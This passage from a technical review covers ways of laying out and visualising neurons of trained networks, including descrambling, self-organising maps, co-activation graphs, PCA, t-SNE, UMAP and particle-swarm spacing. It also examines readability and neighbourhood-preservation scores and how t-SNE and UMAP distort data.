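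The colours can show where each kind of information is concentrated, but not which kind is strongest in a layer, because Nordfors scales each colour to its own highest-scoring neurons. If the highest language score were 0.05 and the highest archetype score 0.5, both would appear at full strength.

The larger problem is that Nordfors doesn't describe how the neurons were scored. The paper comes with sets of neurons, texts and code for repeating its other experiments, but without the scoring method, nobody else can check whether the scores measure what their names suggest. The position of the language neurons is at least plausible, since earlier studies that Nordfors cites found language-specific neurons in the first and last layers.

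Nordfors also tested sets of neurons by silencing them, which means setting their activations to zero. Each set contained 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4 per cent of the total. In one test, the model read a text about a collapsing ecosystem and correctly described its pattern as a critical transition. After Nordfors silenced the tipping-point neurons, the model instead named the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate their ability, and gave the subject as "Ecological Nonsense". Nordfors counts this as losing the archetype but keeping the topic. Silencing at least as many randomly chosen neurons did not change the answers.

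This suggests that the scores identify neurons that matter for recognising an archetype. The evidence that archetypes and topics are separate is weaker. Nordfors wrote the texts for the test and selected which results to show. Silencing removed the archetype on most texts, but it left the topic intact less often. Silencing doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, so it can't confirm the pattern of bands.

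### Descrambling

Sorting keeps each neuron's values together in one row, whereas *descrambling* replaces each row with a mixture of several neurons' values, in the hope that the mixtures are easier to read. Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups* for networks that process scientific signals, where neurons often don't correspond to anything with a name.

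Let **s** be the list of a layer's weighted sums for one input, before the activation function. Descrambling multiplies this list by a matrix P to give P**s**, the version that a person will look at. As with a permutation, undoing P afterwards leaves the network's output unchanged. Amey and colleagues choose P to make P**s** as smooth as possible across all inputs at once, by minimising the total of

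‖DP**s**‖²

where D calculates how sharply the list bends at each point, and the double bars with the square mean adding up the squares of the results. In its simplest form, the bend at three neighbouring values *a*, *b*, *c* is *a* − 2*b* + *c*. For 1, 3, 2 this is −3, while for 1, 2, 3 it is 0. Setting P to zero would make everything perfectly smooth but destroy the information, so Amey and colleagues allow only rotations.

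Amey and colleagues tested the method on DEERNet, a small network that estimates distances within molecules from a magnetic measurement. The first layer's weights looked like noise before descrambling and like interlocking waves afterwards. They broke these waves down into frequencies and found that the layer removes high-frequency noise and the constant background, and also rescales the frequencies. They interpreted the second layer as converting oscillations into distances. To check this, they built a replacement from standard signal filters and a fitted matrix, which performed similarly to the network, although the filters sometimes needed adjusting. This strongly supports the interpretation, but recognising the operations took expertise. They concede that a non-specialist might still find the descrambled weights unreadable.

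If P can only be a permutation, descrambling sorts the neurons. This is closely related to CNNVis's method, which maximises the similarity of neighbouring rows. When rows are scaled to length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so maximising the similarity of neighbours is the same as minimising the squared jumps between them, whereas descrambling penalises bends.

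*On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling* (Sule, Spencer and Czaja, 2024) gives an exact solution for the case where P can be any rotation or reflection. The first step is to find the layer's *principal components*, which are patterns of activity across the neurons, ordered from strongest to weakest. P then turns the strongest pattern into the smoothest possible wave, the next strongest into the next smoothest, and so on.

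They also conclude that P is a permutation of the neurons when the layer is a convolution that moves one step at a time and its inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong. This doesn't seem right in general, because their derivation reorders the waves rather than the neurons. P has to turn the layer's strongest pattern into the smoothest wave, which is flat, with the same value for every neuron, but reordering neurons can't make an uneven pattern flat. A filter that responds to differences between neighbouring inputs produces no flat patterns, so no permutation could be the best solution for it. In any case, the neurons here are positions within one channel, which already have a meaningful order.

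The exact solution also means that the method always produces waves along the neuron axis, so the waves aren't evidence of what the network has learned. The network determines which inputs produce each wave. Sule and colleagues compared the input patterns in the weights of DEERNet's first layer with those in the equation that describes the measurement. The patterns in the weights looked like a noisier version of those in the equation, which supports the original interpretation.

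Several choices of P can be equally good. Sule and colleagues computed P for DEERNet in four ways and got four different matrices, but the descrambled weights were nearly the same. The exact solution gave the cleanest result, with about 1 per cent of the weights' norm outside the main frequency band, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for three versions of the step-by-step search and 79 per cent before descrambling. Sule and colleagues add that the method can miss patterns that are non-linear or spread across several layers.

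### What a line cannot show

A neuron on a line has at most two neighbours, so a neuron that is similar to three separate groups can't sit beside all of them. It can sit between two of the groups only if they are next to each other.

Suppose the five-neuron example has a sixth neuron with averages of 4 for cats, 0 for dogs and 3 for birds. Its similarity is 0.8 to neuron 3, the cat neuron, and 0.6 to neuron 2, the bird neuron, but these two are at opposite ends of the line. The six neurons form a ring, from cats to dogs to birds and back to cats, so putting them on a line means breaking the ring somewhere. Three orders tie for the highest sum, 3.6, and each puts a pair of neurons with a similarity of 0.6 at opposite ends.

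Nordfors has the same problem, because hues form a circle. The picture cuts the circle where language meets topic, so neurons that mix the two can end up at either the top or the bottom. A neuron with equal scores for language, archetype and topic is grey and has no hue to sort by. If the scores are nearly equal, small errors in them can move the neuron a long way. This matters because Nordfors finds that most neurons contribute to several things.

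The problem gets worse when neurons differ in many independent ways. Stringer and colleagues simulated neurons that each responded to one location in a square, then sorted them along a line. The line wound back and forth to fill the square, so neurons for neighbouring locations could end up far apart. Using 800 clusters instead of 100 kept more of each neuron's closest neighbours nearby, but they thought this was unlikely to make the picture much easier to understand. They reached similar conclusions when they sorted neurons in AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, by their responses to 5,000 photographs.

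Sorting neurons along a line leaves the plot's other axis free for the inputs, so one picture can show a layer's responses to thousands of them. Placing neurons on a plane gives each one more room for neighbours, but it uses both axes, so each input or group of inputs needs a separate picture.

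## Placing the neurons of a trained network on a plane

On a plane, a neuron that resembles several groups can be placed near all of them. Krug and colleagues compared eleven ways of computing such a layout for an already trained network. Six are separate methods, and the other five each combine one of the six with a step that spaces the neurons evenly.

The simplest test case was a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its neuron activation profile has ten groups, one per digit, so each neuron has a list of ten numbers. Every method turns these 128 lists into 128 points on the plane. The points keep the same positions for all ten digits, and only their colours change. Two neurons that behave alike for nine digits may therefore be next to each other but have very different colours on the map for the tenth.

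### Self-organising maps

A self-organising map is a grid of positions, each holding a list of numbers as long as a neuron's profile. For a layer of *N* neurons, each side of the grid has √*N* + 1 positions, rounded down. A layer of 128 neurons therefore gets a 12 by 12 grid, whose 144 positions are enough for every neuron to have its own.

As Krug describes the training, the algorithm takes one neuron's profile, finds the position whose list is closest to it, and moves that list a little towards the profile. It also moves the lists at all other positions, but moves them less the further they are from that position on the grid. After ten passes through the 128 profiles, adjacent positions hold similar lists. Each neuron then goes to the position whose list is closest to its profile in Euclidean distance.

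When several neurons end up at the same position, Krug and colleagues spread them evenly around a circle with a radius of 0.2. Grid positions are 1 unit apart, so neurons that share a position are at most 0.4 units apart and at least 0.6 units from any others.

Training makes nearby positions similar, but positions far apart can also end up similar. In the test, this was the only method that split neurons with similar activity into several separate regions. If two opposite corners of the grid start with similar lists, the same kind of neuron can be placed in both. The map then shows one group as two red patches, which a viewer could easily mistake for neurons with different roles.

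An even grid also hides how different neighbours are, because adjacent positions are always 1 unit apart, whether their lists are nearly identical or have little in common. *torchsom* (2025), a software library for self-organising maps, addresses this with a distance map, which shows how far apart the lists at neighbouring positions are and so reveals the boundaries between clusters. It also draws a hit map, which shows how many data points landed on each position.

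### A graph of the most similar pairs

The 128 neurons form 8,128 pairs. To build the co-activation graph, Krug and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of every pair and join the most similar 7.5 per cent of pairs with lines, called edges. The graph has about 610 edges, an average of nine to ten per neuron. Krug chose 7.5 per cent by trying it on several networks and checking how well connected the graphs were.

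Some neurons may still have no path to the rest, and a drawing algorithm would leave large gaps around them. The method therefore links each smaller part of the graph to the largest part by connecting the two most similar neurons, one from each part. The Fruchterman–Reingold algorithm then positions the neurons by treating edges as springs that pull them together, while all neurons push each other apart.

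The graph records which pairs are most similar, but not how similar they are. A pair just above the cut-off gets the same edge as two identical neurons, and a pair just below it gets none. A single cut-off also favours large, uniform groups. If 35 of the neurons were nearly identical, their 595 pairs could use up almost all of the edges. The other 93 would share about 15 edges, and most would depend on one added link, possibly to a neuron they hardly resemble. In the test, the method packed groups of similar neurons into dense clumps.

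### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

General-purpose methods for reducing long lists of numbers to two coordinates can also place neurons. The oldest one Krug and colleagues tried is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction in which the 128 profiles vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most. A neuron's positions along these two directions are its coordinates.

A profile with ten groups averages zero, so it can vary in nine independent directions. PCA keeps two and drops the other seven. Dropping directions never lengthens distances, so two neurons that are far apart on the map have different profiles. Two that are close together may still differ in any of the dropped directions.

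Another advantage of PCA is that the same data always produces the same picture. *HOLE* (2025), a tool for visualising a network's activations, uses PCA for this reason, though its points are inputs rather than neurons. According to the paper, this makes pictures comparable across layers and models, whereas t-SNE and UMAP results vary from run to run. The comparability claim is too strong for neurons, because two layers have different principal components, so the same position on their maps doesn't mean the same thing. But *HOLE* usefully guards against PCA's distortions by finding clusters from the full activations and using PCA only to decide where to draw them.

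t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) concentrate on keeping each neuron's nearest neighbours nearby. t-SNE turns distances into probabilities that two neurons are neighbours, then moves the points until the probabilities on the map are as close as possible to those in the data. UMAP builds a graph that links each neuron to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones, and arranges the points to fit it. Both can separate groups that PCA would draw on top of each other.

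The drawback is that the distances between groups and the sizes of groups on the map mean little. These two methods also produced the most uneven layouts in Krug's comparison, with tight islands of neurons and wide gaps between them.

The choice of distance matters here too. Krug and colleagues don't name one for t-SNE or UMAP, and the standard software for both uses Euclidean distance unless the user changes it. Euclidean distance would tend to separate a strongly responding neuron from a weakly responding one with the same preferences.

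*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) preserves more of the distances between neurons. It computes a diffusion map, which treats two neurons as close if random walks that start from them and step between similar neurons tend to reach the same places. Multidimensional scaling then arranges the neurons on a plane so that the distances between them match those in the diffusion map as closely as possible. The paper uses this picture to choose groups of neurons and plots each group's average activity over time for different directions of motion. Because the picture serves as a guide for closer inspection, uneven spacing does little harm.

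### The particle swarm

Empty areas are a bigger problem for a map that someone will colour in. Krug and colleagues wanted a round picture without gaps, like the map of a head, so they also tried a method that optimises similarity and spacing together. They adapted it from particle swarm optimisation, which searches for the best solution to a problem by moving a swarm of points. In their version, each point is a neuron, and the points only push and pull each other into place over 1,000 steps. Krug notes that, unlike in the original method, the points have no common goal.

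The *global force* depends on how similar two neurons are. Write *c* for the cosine distance between their profiles, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity and so runs from 0 for the same pattern to 2 for opposite patterns. Let *m* be the largest such distance in the layer. The force between the two neurons is

1.5 × (1 − *c*/*m*³) − 0.5 × e^(−*c*/2)

where a positive result pulls them together and a negative one pushes them apart. The *local force* ignores similarity and depends only on *d*, the distance between the two neurons on the map:

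1.5/(*d* + 1)³ − 15 × e^(−*d*/2)

In both formulas, the first term is an attraction and the second a repulsion. The force on each neuron is the average over its pairs with the other 127 neurons.

The global force should make similar neurons attract and dissimilar ones repel, but the printed formula doesn't do this in most cases. If the layer contains two neurons with opposite profiles, *m* is 2, and the force is 1.00 between identical neurons, 1.01 between unrelated ones and 0.94 between opposite ones, so they all attract each other almost equally. A pair can repel only if *m* is below about 1.1, which would mean that no two neurons in the layer had clearly opposite preferences. The cube may be meant to apply to the whole fraction, but even then, with *m* at 2, only pairs with a distance above about 1.9 would repel. The swarm did form regions of similar neurons in the test, so the software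 may compute something different from the printed formula.

The local force behaves as follows:

| Distance on the map | Local force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.5 | repels |
| 1 | −8.9 | repels |
| 5 | −1.2 | repels |
| 10 | −0.10 | repels |
| 20 | −0.0005 | repels |
| 24 | about 0 | balance |
| 28 | +0.00005 | attracts, at its strongest |
| 40 | +0.00002 | attracts |

Two neurons repel each other up to a distance of about 24 units and attract each other beyond it. Krug and colleagues included the attraction to close gaps, but with these constants it can hardly do so. If each step moves a neuron by a distance equal to the force, the attraction could move it by at most 0.05 units in 1,000 steps.

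Gaps close mostly because the neurons repel each other. If three neurons lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 11, the neuron at 0 pushes the middle one to the right with a force of 8.9, while the neuron at 11 pushes it to the left with a force of only 0.10. The average of the two forces is 4.4 to the right, so the middle neuron moves into the gap.

The two forces take turns. At step *t*, the weight of the local force is

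½ × (tanh(9*t*/1000 − 3) + 1)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and the global force has the rest of the weight. The local force starts at 0.2 per cent and reaches 8 per cent at step 200, 50 per cent at step 333 and 95 per cent at step 500. In the second half of the run, there is almost nothing but spacing.

The local force takes over earlier than the weights suggest because it is much stronger at short range. Two identical neurons attract each other with a global force of 1, but at the same point they also repel each other with a local force of 13.5. Their repulsion overtakes their attraction at around step 190, when the local force has only 7 per cent of the weight.

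This leaves little time for sorting. The neurons start at random positions, so many have to cross the map to reach similar neurons, and any neurons in the way push them back. A neuron that hasn't arrived when the local force takes over is stuck among dissimilar ones. Krug found several neurons with low activity inside regions of high activity and suggests that the two aims interfered with each other.

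### Similarity first, spacing second

The combined methods avoid this by handling similarity and spacing separately. One of the other five methods first places the neurons by similarity, regardless of gaps or crowding. The swarm then runs for 1,000 steps with only the local force. UMAP followed by spacing did best overall in the tests, and Krug and colleagues used this version in their later work on photographs of faces.

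The order matters because UMAP lets similar neurons gather without forcing them to keep their distance. The spacing step then mostly pushes the neurons outwards, which tends to keep similar ones together. If it started from random positions, it would only spread unrelated neurons evenly. Separating the steps also leaves fewer constants to balance, which is the reason Krug and colleagues give for trying it.

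The spacing step doesn't use information about similarity, so it can't correct mistakes. If a self-organising map has split a group between two corners, the group stays split. The step also isn't entirely dependable. Krug computed each layout 100 times and was surprised by how much the results varied, even when starting from PCA, which gives the same coordinates every time. Krug suspects that neurons sometimes land too close together and then push each other too far apart.

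The local force also makes the outline round. Neurons repel each other when they are within 24 units. A fresh self-organising map of this layer measures only 15.6 units from corner to corner, so every pair repels and the whole layout swells outwards. Because the constants are in fixed units, the scale of the starting layout matters. If all activations were twice as large, the PCA coordinates would be too, and the neurons would spread differently unless the coordinates were rescaled first.

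When the neurons are spaced evenly over the disc, the area a group covers is proportional to the number of neurons in it. For example, if UMAP puts 100 of the 128 neurons in one tight cluster and the other 28 in a loose one far away, the first group covers about 78 per cent of the disc after spacing. Before spacing, the loose cluster might have looked like the larger group.

But the disc no longer shows that there were two separate groups of neurons, or that one was much more uniform than the other. Two neurons from the facing edges of these groups, once separated by a wide gap, may now be next to each other and look as closely related as any other neighbours. Only their colours can reveal the difference, and only if the two groups differ for the digit on display. It would be sensible to add a distance map like those *torchsom* draws, by computing the cosine distance between the profiles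 of neighbouring neurons and drawing a line wherever it is large.

### Drawing the activations

Once every neuron has a position, Krug and colleagues draw one picture for each group of inputs:

1. Rescale the coordinates so that both the horizontal and the vertical positions run from 0 to 1.
2. Give each neuron a colour according to its profile value for the group.
3. Fill in the colours between the neurons on a grid of 100 by 100 pixels.

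Rescaling lets a viewer compare layouts of different sizes, but it stretches the two directions by different amounts. A PCA layout is usually wider than it is tall because the first component captures more variation than the second, and rescaling hides this difference by making the layout square.

The colours run from blue through white to red. White is always zero, where the neuron's average for the group equals its average over all groups. The profile value furthest from zero, across all neurons and groups in a layer, sets both ends of the scale. If the values run from −2 to 4, then 4 is full red, −4 would be full blue, and −2 is half-strength blue. Equal colours therefore mean equal values on all the maps of one layer. Maps of different layers usually have different scales, so a viewer can't compare their colours directly.

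One neuron with very large activations can make all the others look faint. In the earlier example with cats, dogs and birds, neurons A and E have the same preferences, but E responds ten times as strongly. Cosine similarity ignores this difference in scale and places them together, but the colours still show it. On the map for cats, E's value of 40 sets the colour scale, so A's value of 4 gets only a tenth of the full red.

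The third step, interpolation, produces most of what a viewer sees. The picture has 10,000 pixels and the layer has 128 neurons, so at least 98 per cent of the pixels show values that belong to no neuron. If a neuron with a value of 4 is separated by a gap from one with a value of −2, the interpolated values fall steadily from the first to the second and reach zero two-thirds of the way across. Two-thirds of the gap is therefore red, although it contains no neurons.

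Krug shows how misleading interpolated colours can be with a t-SNE layout coloured for the digit 0. The most active neurons formed a small group near the centre, surrounded by empty space. Interpolation coloured that space red, so most of the layer seemed highly active. This is the main practical argument for spacing the neurons evenly, which reduces the coloured gaps between them but doesn't remove them. White areas are also ambiguous. They can contain neurons that respond to the digit 0 no differently from the average, or they can be a transition between red and blue neurons. Plotting the neurons as dots on top of the colours would make the difference clear in most cases.

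In a convolutional layer, each point on the map is a channel, so the method has to reduce a grid of values to one colour. Krug tried the mean of the grid, its maximum and the value at its centre. Suppose a channel has a 5 by 5 grid with a value of 10 at one position and −0.5 at the other 24. Its mean is −0.08, which is almost white, while its maximum of 10 could be the deepest red on the map. If the 10 isn't at the centre, the centre value is −0.5, which is pale blue.

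The mean hides strong responses in small areas, but the maximum is nearly always positive, so it turned large parts of the maps red for every digit and made the maps hard to tell apart. The centre value was no better than the mean, although Krug had expected it to work well when the images had been shifted to put the most important point in the middle. Krug therefore kept the mean.

Colouring by the mean can also break up regions for reasons that have little to do with the layout. Two adjacent channels may have grids with nearly the same pattern but means of opposite sign.

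### Wide layers

Most of these methods compare neurons in pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the layer's width. Wider layers also leave less room for each neuron in the picture. The largest circle that fits into 100 by 100 pixels has an area of 7,854 pixels:

| Neurons or channels | Pairs | Pixels for each one |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8,128 | 61 |
| 512 | 130,816 | 15 |
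| 2,048 | 2,096,128 | 3.8 |
| 9,216 | 42,462,720 | 0.9 |

Computation time hardly matters for a small layer. Krug computed 100 layouts of the 128 neurons in about 2 minutes with the swarm alone (about a second per layout), 43 minutes with UMAP followed by spacing (26 seconds per layout), and almost 5 hours with t-SNE followed by spacing (just under 3 minutes per layout).

The swarm compares every pair of neurons at each of its 1,000 steps, which makes 8 million comparisons for a layer of 128 neurons and 42 billion for one of 9,216. If running time grew in proportion, a layout that takes one second for the small layer would take nearly an hour and a half for the large one, and a deep network has many layers. Skipping pairs more than about 20 units apart, where the local force is close to zero, could save much of this time.

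A wider layer would also need a picture with more pixels. Krug and colleagues mapped two layers of the image classifier VGG16, one with 128 channels and one with 512. The regions in the wider layer had more ragged outlines, which they suggest may be because each channel covers a smaller part of the map. At the original resolution, a layer of 9,216 neurons has more neurons than pixels, so some neurons would have no visible effect.

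Very narrow layers have too few neurons to form recognisable regions, so Krug gave the convolutional digit classifiers 128 filters per layer, although fewer would have been enough to recognise the digits.

### Maps of activation space and of weights

Vision researchers have also fitted self-organising maps to trained image classifiers, but each position on these maps represents a pattern of activations across a layer, not a single neuron. They train the map on the activations that thousands of photographs produce in a late layer. In AlexNet, the layer before the output has 4,096 neurons, so each position holds a list of 4,096 numbers. To colour the map for a new photograph, they compare its activations with the list at each position.

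Such a map can have distinct areas for animals and objects, or for faces and scenes. Each position stands for a pattern across the whole layer, not a single neuron. The map can't show where neuron 73 is, because that neuron contributes to every position, but it can show a feature that the network spreads over many neurons.

Work on language models has still mapped individual neurons, but described them by their weights. Mayoral-Vilches, Osuna and Cornago (2026), in *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, drew an atlas of a 32-layer language model for cybersecurity, with 9,216 neurons in each layer's feed-forward block. Each neuron has two lists of incoming weights and one list of outgoing weights, and each list contains 2,560 numbers.

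The atlas scales each list to a standard length and joins the three into one list of 7,680 numbers. PCA reduces this to 48 numbers, and UMAP reduces those to two coordinates. The atlas then rescales the coordinates so that all but the most outlying neurons fit into a square, and moves the outliers to its edge. The outliers make up about 3 per cent of the neurons in two of the layers and 6 per cent in the last one.

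The atlas divides each square into a 20 by 20 grid and shades each cell by the number of neurons in it, from white for none to dark grey for many. It doesn't spread the neurons out or interpolate between them. An average cell contains 23 neurons. In layer 1, the fullest cell away from the edge contains 88. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues exclude the outer ring of cells when they set the grey scale because the outliers collect there.

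Grey therefore shows how crowded the map is, not how active the neurons are. Any measurement of the neurons appears on top in colour, while the map underneath stays the same. The atlas keeps the crowding visible and leaves empty cells white, whereas a topographic activation map evens out the crowding and fills the gaps with colour.

The atlas describes neurons by their weights, so it needs no input texts, but it can place neurons that always respond together far apart. The positions also reflect only a small part of the weights, because UMAP receives only the first 48 principal components. In layer 1, the three strongest account for 0.18, 0.11 and 0.09 per cent of the variation. Each later component accounts for no more than the one before it, so all 48 together account for less than 5 per cent. Outside the last layer, the cosine similarity between a neuron's weights and those of its nearest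 neighbour is typically about 0.08, so even a perfect layout would place mostly dissimilar neurons side by side.

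## Checking whether a map can be trusted

Published scores for topographic maps mostly measure how easy a map is to read. An easily read map can still put the wrong neurons together, and even a map that puts the right ones together can show little about how the network reaches its answers. Each of these problems needs its own check.

### Scoring how readable a map is

Krug and colleagues wanted maps with a few large regions, and tried several ways of scoring this. Two of their scores alter the picture and measure how much it changes, which is a lot for a speckled map and little for one with large, smooth regions. One score blurs the picture at ten strengths, with radii from 2 to 20 pixels. The other shrinks it from 100 by 100 pixels to ten smaller sizes, from 55 by 55 down to 10 by 10, and enlarges it again. Each score combines the mean squared differences from the original over all ten versions,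 and lower is better.

The blurring score also penalises sharp borders between regions, even though they help a viewer. Resizing preserves edges better. But a completely white map would score perfectly on both, because neither blurring nor resizing would change it.

Two other scores are the number of regions and their average size. The software finds red and blue regions separately, ignoring pixels that are nearly white and dropping regions smaller than 10 pixels. A few large regions are better than many small ones, but large regions can still be tangled together.

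*Size-weighted convexity* therefore takes shape into account. A region's convexity is the length of a rubber band stretched around it divided by the length of its outline. A disc has a convexity of 1, and dents in the outline lower it. Krug multiplies each region's convexity by the region's share of the map's area, averages the products for each colour, and averages the two colours' results. If the map has regions of only one colour, that colour's average is the final score.

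Here is the calculation for a map with one red region and two blue ones:

| Region | Share of area | Convexity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Blue | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Blue | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Red scores 0.36 and blue scores (0.16 + 0.05)/2 = 0.105, so the map scores about 0.23.

The averaging has odd effects. Erasing the smaller blue region would raise the blue score to 0.16 and the map's score to 0.26, although the map would then show less. A map divided into a red half and a blue half can score at most 0.5, while a solid red map scores 1. In their study of face photographs, Krug and colleagues instead describe a weighted sum without the averages. That would give the example 0.57, so scores from the two formulas aren't comparable.

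Krug tried all five scores on nine hand-made maps and chose size-weighted convexity. As intended, it rated the ideal maps highest and the scattered ones lowest, but it barely distinguished a map with large interwoven regions from maps that Krug considered much clearer.

Nine drawings and the researchers' own judgement are weak evidence of what other people can read. Krug and colleagues state that their technique is "interpretable without expert knowledge in Machine Learning", but also write that drawing useful insights from the maps takes practice, and recommend starting with toy examples. Neither their paper nor the one on faces reports a test with users. The developers of CNNVis did ask experts to try their tool. A proper test could give some people maps of a network with a known fault and others the same activations as a sorted table, then compare how often each group finds the fault.

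### Which layouts score best

Krug computed each layout 100 times and compared the scores with a random baseline, which spaced the neurons evenly without regard to similarity. For the fully connected digit classifier, UMAP followed by spacing had the highest average size-weighted convexity, and t-SNE followed by spacing had the second highest. The versions that started from PCA, a self-organising map or a co-activation graph were in the middle. The particle swarm on its own was not significantly better than the random baseline, even though it uses similarity.

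UMAP's scores also varied more than t-SNE's, so a single UMAP layout could be worse than a t-SNE one. Someone who needs a readable map could compute several layouts and keep the one with the highest score. But the score measures only readability, so two layouts with the same score can put different neurons next to each other.

The two methods with the best scores were also the slowest. This hardly matters for one map, but it adds up over many layers.

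For convolutional networks, studies differ on which layout method works best. Krug and colleagues found that UMAP with spacing ranked best on blurring, resizing, and the number and size of regions. Krug's dissertation used a different convolutional digit classifier and also measured size-weighted convexity. PCA with spacing had the best average convexity score, followed by UMAP with spacing, although UMAP produced the best individual layouts. The dissertation found no significant difference between the two methods in the number or size of regions when each channel's colour showed its mean or centre value.

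The choice between PCA and UMAP probably makes little difference to how readable these convolutional maps are. Krug preferred UMAP because it did well for both types of network.

### High scores for poor maps

The scores are most misleading when a map contains little information. Colouring each channel by its maximum value made Krug's maps largely red and hard to tell apart, yet every layout scored highly, often including the random one. The formula for size-weighted convexity contributes to this, because a map covered by a single red region gets the highest possible score.

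Poor data can also improve the score. When Krug compared centred and randomly placed digits, the centred ones produced the lowest scores and the randomly placed ones produced the highest if they hadn't first been aligned, even though averages of unaligned digits reveal little about them. The differences were small. Krug suspects that averaging misaligned digits made the profiles more uniform, which gave smoother regions that were less specific to each digit.

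The scores also depend on colour strength. In the face study, Krug and colleagues found that real groups generally scored higher than random groups, and took this as support for their results. But the two kinds of map shared a colour scale, so the weaker differences between random groups looked paler, and nearly white pixels don't count towards a region. Some of the gap in scores may therefore reflect how strongly the channels responded rather than how well they formed regions.

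### False neighbours and lost neighbours

Checking whether a map preserves similarities requires comparing it with the neuron profiles behind it, but all five scores use only the finished picture. The blurring score, averaged over all ten digits, gives some evidence of whether neighbouring neurons are similar, because neighbours with different profiles will have different colours on some of the maps. But none of the scores can detect similar neurons that the layout has placed far apart.

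Standard measures of neighbourhood preservation can check whether a map keeps similar neurons together. For each neuron, they compare the *k* neurons with the most similar profiles to the *k* nearest neurons on the map. *Neighbour recall* is the share of the most similar neurons that are also among the nearest. *Trustworthiness* penalises false neighbours, which are close on the map but not similar, and the penalty grows the lower they rank by similarity. *Continuity* penalises lost neighbours, which are similar but not close on the map, and the penalty grows the lower they rank by closeness.

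Suppose six neurons differ in only one respect, so that a line can show their profiles exactly. A is at 0, B at 1, C at 3, D at 7, E at 12 and F at 18. A map puts them all in the right place except F, which ends up beside A at −0.5. With *k* = 1, only A and F have the wrong neighbour:

| Neuron | Nearest on the map | Its rank by similarity | Most similar neuron | Its rank on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
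| A | F | 5 | B | 2 |
| F | A | 5 | E | 5 |

A neighbour should have rank 1, so each of the two false neighbours here is four places off, and the penalties add up to 8. The worst possible total is 24, four places for each of the six neurons, so the trustworthiness is 1 − 8/24 = 0.67. The lost neighbours are one and four places off, so the continuity is 1 − 5/24 = 0.79. Neighbour recall is 4 out of 6.

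For *n* neurons, as long as *k* is less than half of *n*, the worst possible total is

*nk*(2*n* − 3*k* − 1)/2

With 128 neurons and ten neighbours each, this comes to 144,000. As with the other scores, a random layout is a useful baseline. It would recover, on average, about 8 per cent (10/127) of each neuron's ten nearest neighbours.

PCA can lower trustworthiness by drawing distinct groups on top of each other, while a self-organising map can lower continuity by splitting a group between two corners. The measures should use the final positions, because the spacing step can change which neurons are neighbours, and the kind of similarity that the map is supposed to show. If that is cosine similarity, a UMAP layout based on Euclidean distance may do worse than people usually expect of UMAP.

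The most readable layout may not be the most faithful. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) places t-SNE and UMAP in a range of methods that differ in how strongly they pull points together, and reports that weaker attraction gives higher neighbour recall. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) notes that UMAP pulls more strongly than t-SNE and produces more compact clusters. This suggests that t-SNE keeps more of each neuron's nearest neighbours, even though UMAP's maps scored higher for readability. Krug's scores can't show whether this is true for neurons.

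### How t-SNE and UMAP distort data

t-SNE can make weak clusters look strong. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that the same t-SNE plot can come from strongly separated clusters or from clusters that are hardly separated at all. The reason is in how t-SNE turns distances into probabilities. The probability that neuron *i* has neuron *j* as a neighbour is

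e^(−*d*ᵢⱼ²/2*σ*ᵢ²) divided by the sum of the same expression over all other neurons

where *d* is the distance between two profiles and *σ* sets how wide a neighbourhood t-SNE considers. Adding a constant *C* to every squared distance multiplies each of these terms by e^(−*C*/2*σ*ᵢ²). This factor appears both above and below the division, so it cancels out.

For example, two groups of neurons might have a distance of 1 within each group and 3 between them. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 101 and 109, which correspond to distances of 10.05 and 10.44. Neurons in different groups were three times as far apart as neurons in the same group, but are now only 4 per cent further apart. t-SNE's probabilities are exactly the same in both cases, so its map can't show the difference.

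Bergam and colleagues showed this with measurements of 2,638 cells. They built an impostor data set with much weaker clusters, and its t-SNE plot was practically indistinguishable from the original's. UMAP doesn't have exactly the same mathematical property, but its plots of the two data sets also looked alike apart from the positions of the clusters.

Trustworthiness and continuity wouldn't reveal the impostor either, because they use only the order of the distances, which the impostor preserves. The actual similarities are therefore worth checking too, for instance by comparing the average similarity within a group with the average between groups.

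Bergam and colleagues also found the opposite problem, where almost identical data produces very different plots. They started with 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by about 1 per cent. The plots from both t-SNE and UMAP depended heavily on which changes they made.

This extreme case requires data with many independent directions, so it doesn't apply to every neuron map. A profile with ten groups has only nine, too few for 128 neurons to be almost equally far apart. The problem is more likely with profiles based on thousands of individual inputs, or with maps based on weights. In the weight-based atlas by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, for example, most neurons are about equally dissimilar. The atlas applies PCA before UMAP, but Bergam and colleagues found that PCA doesn't always prevent t-SNE from exaggerating clusters.

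Unusual neurons may also look ordinary. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large data sets, t-SNE can't place a single outlier further from the other points than roughly 3.3 times the width of the rest of the plot, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. In a test with 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate. Someone looking for a neuron that behaves unlike any other should therefore search the profiles directly.

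A point in the middle of the data can distort a map even more. Bergam and colleagues added one point at the average of 400 points that formed two clusters in 2,000 dimensions. The new point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, but adding several could change the shapes of its clusters considerably. In a layer, neurons with almost flat profiles could have a similar effect, which is another reason to leave them out of the layout.

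*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) finds that t-SNE and UMAP aren't continuous, so a tiny change in a point's data can make it jump to another part of the plot. Two nearly identical neurons could therefore appear far apart. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) shows that even data with very clear clusters can need many dimensions to show correctly which points are neighbours. A map that shows the clusters correctly can still misrepresent which neurons are closest within them.

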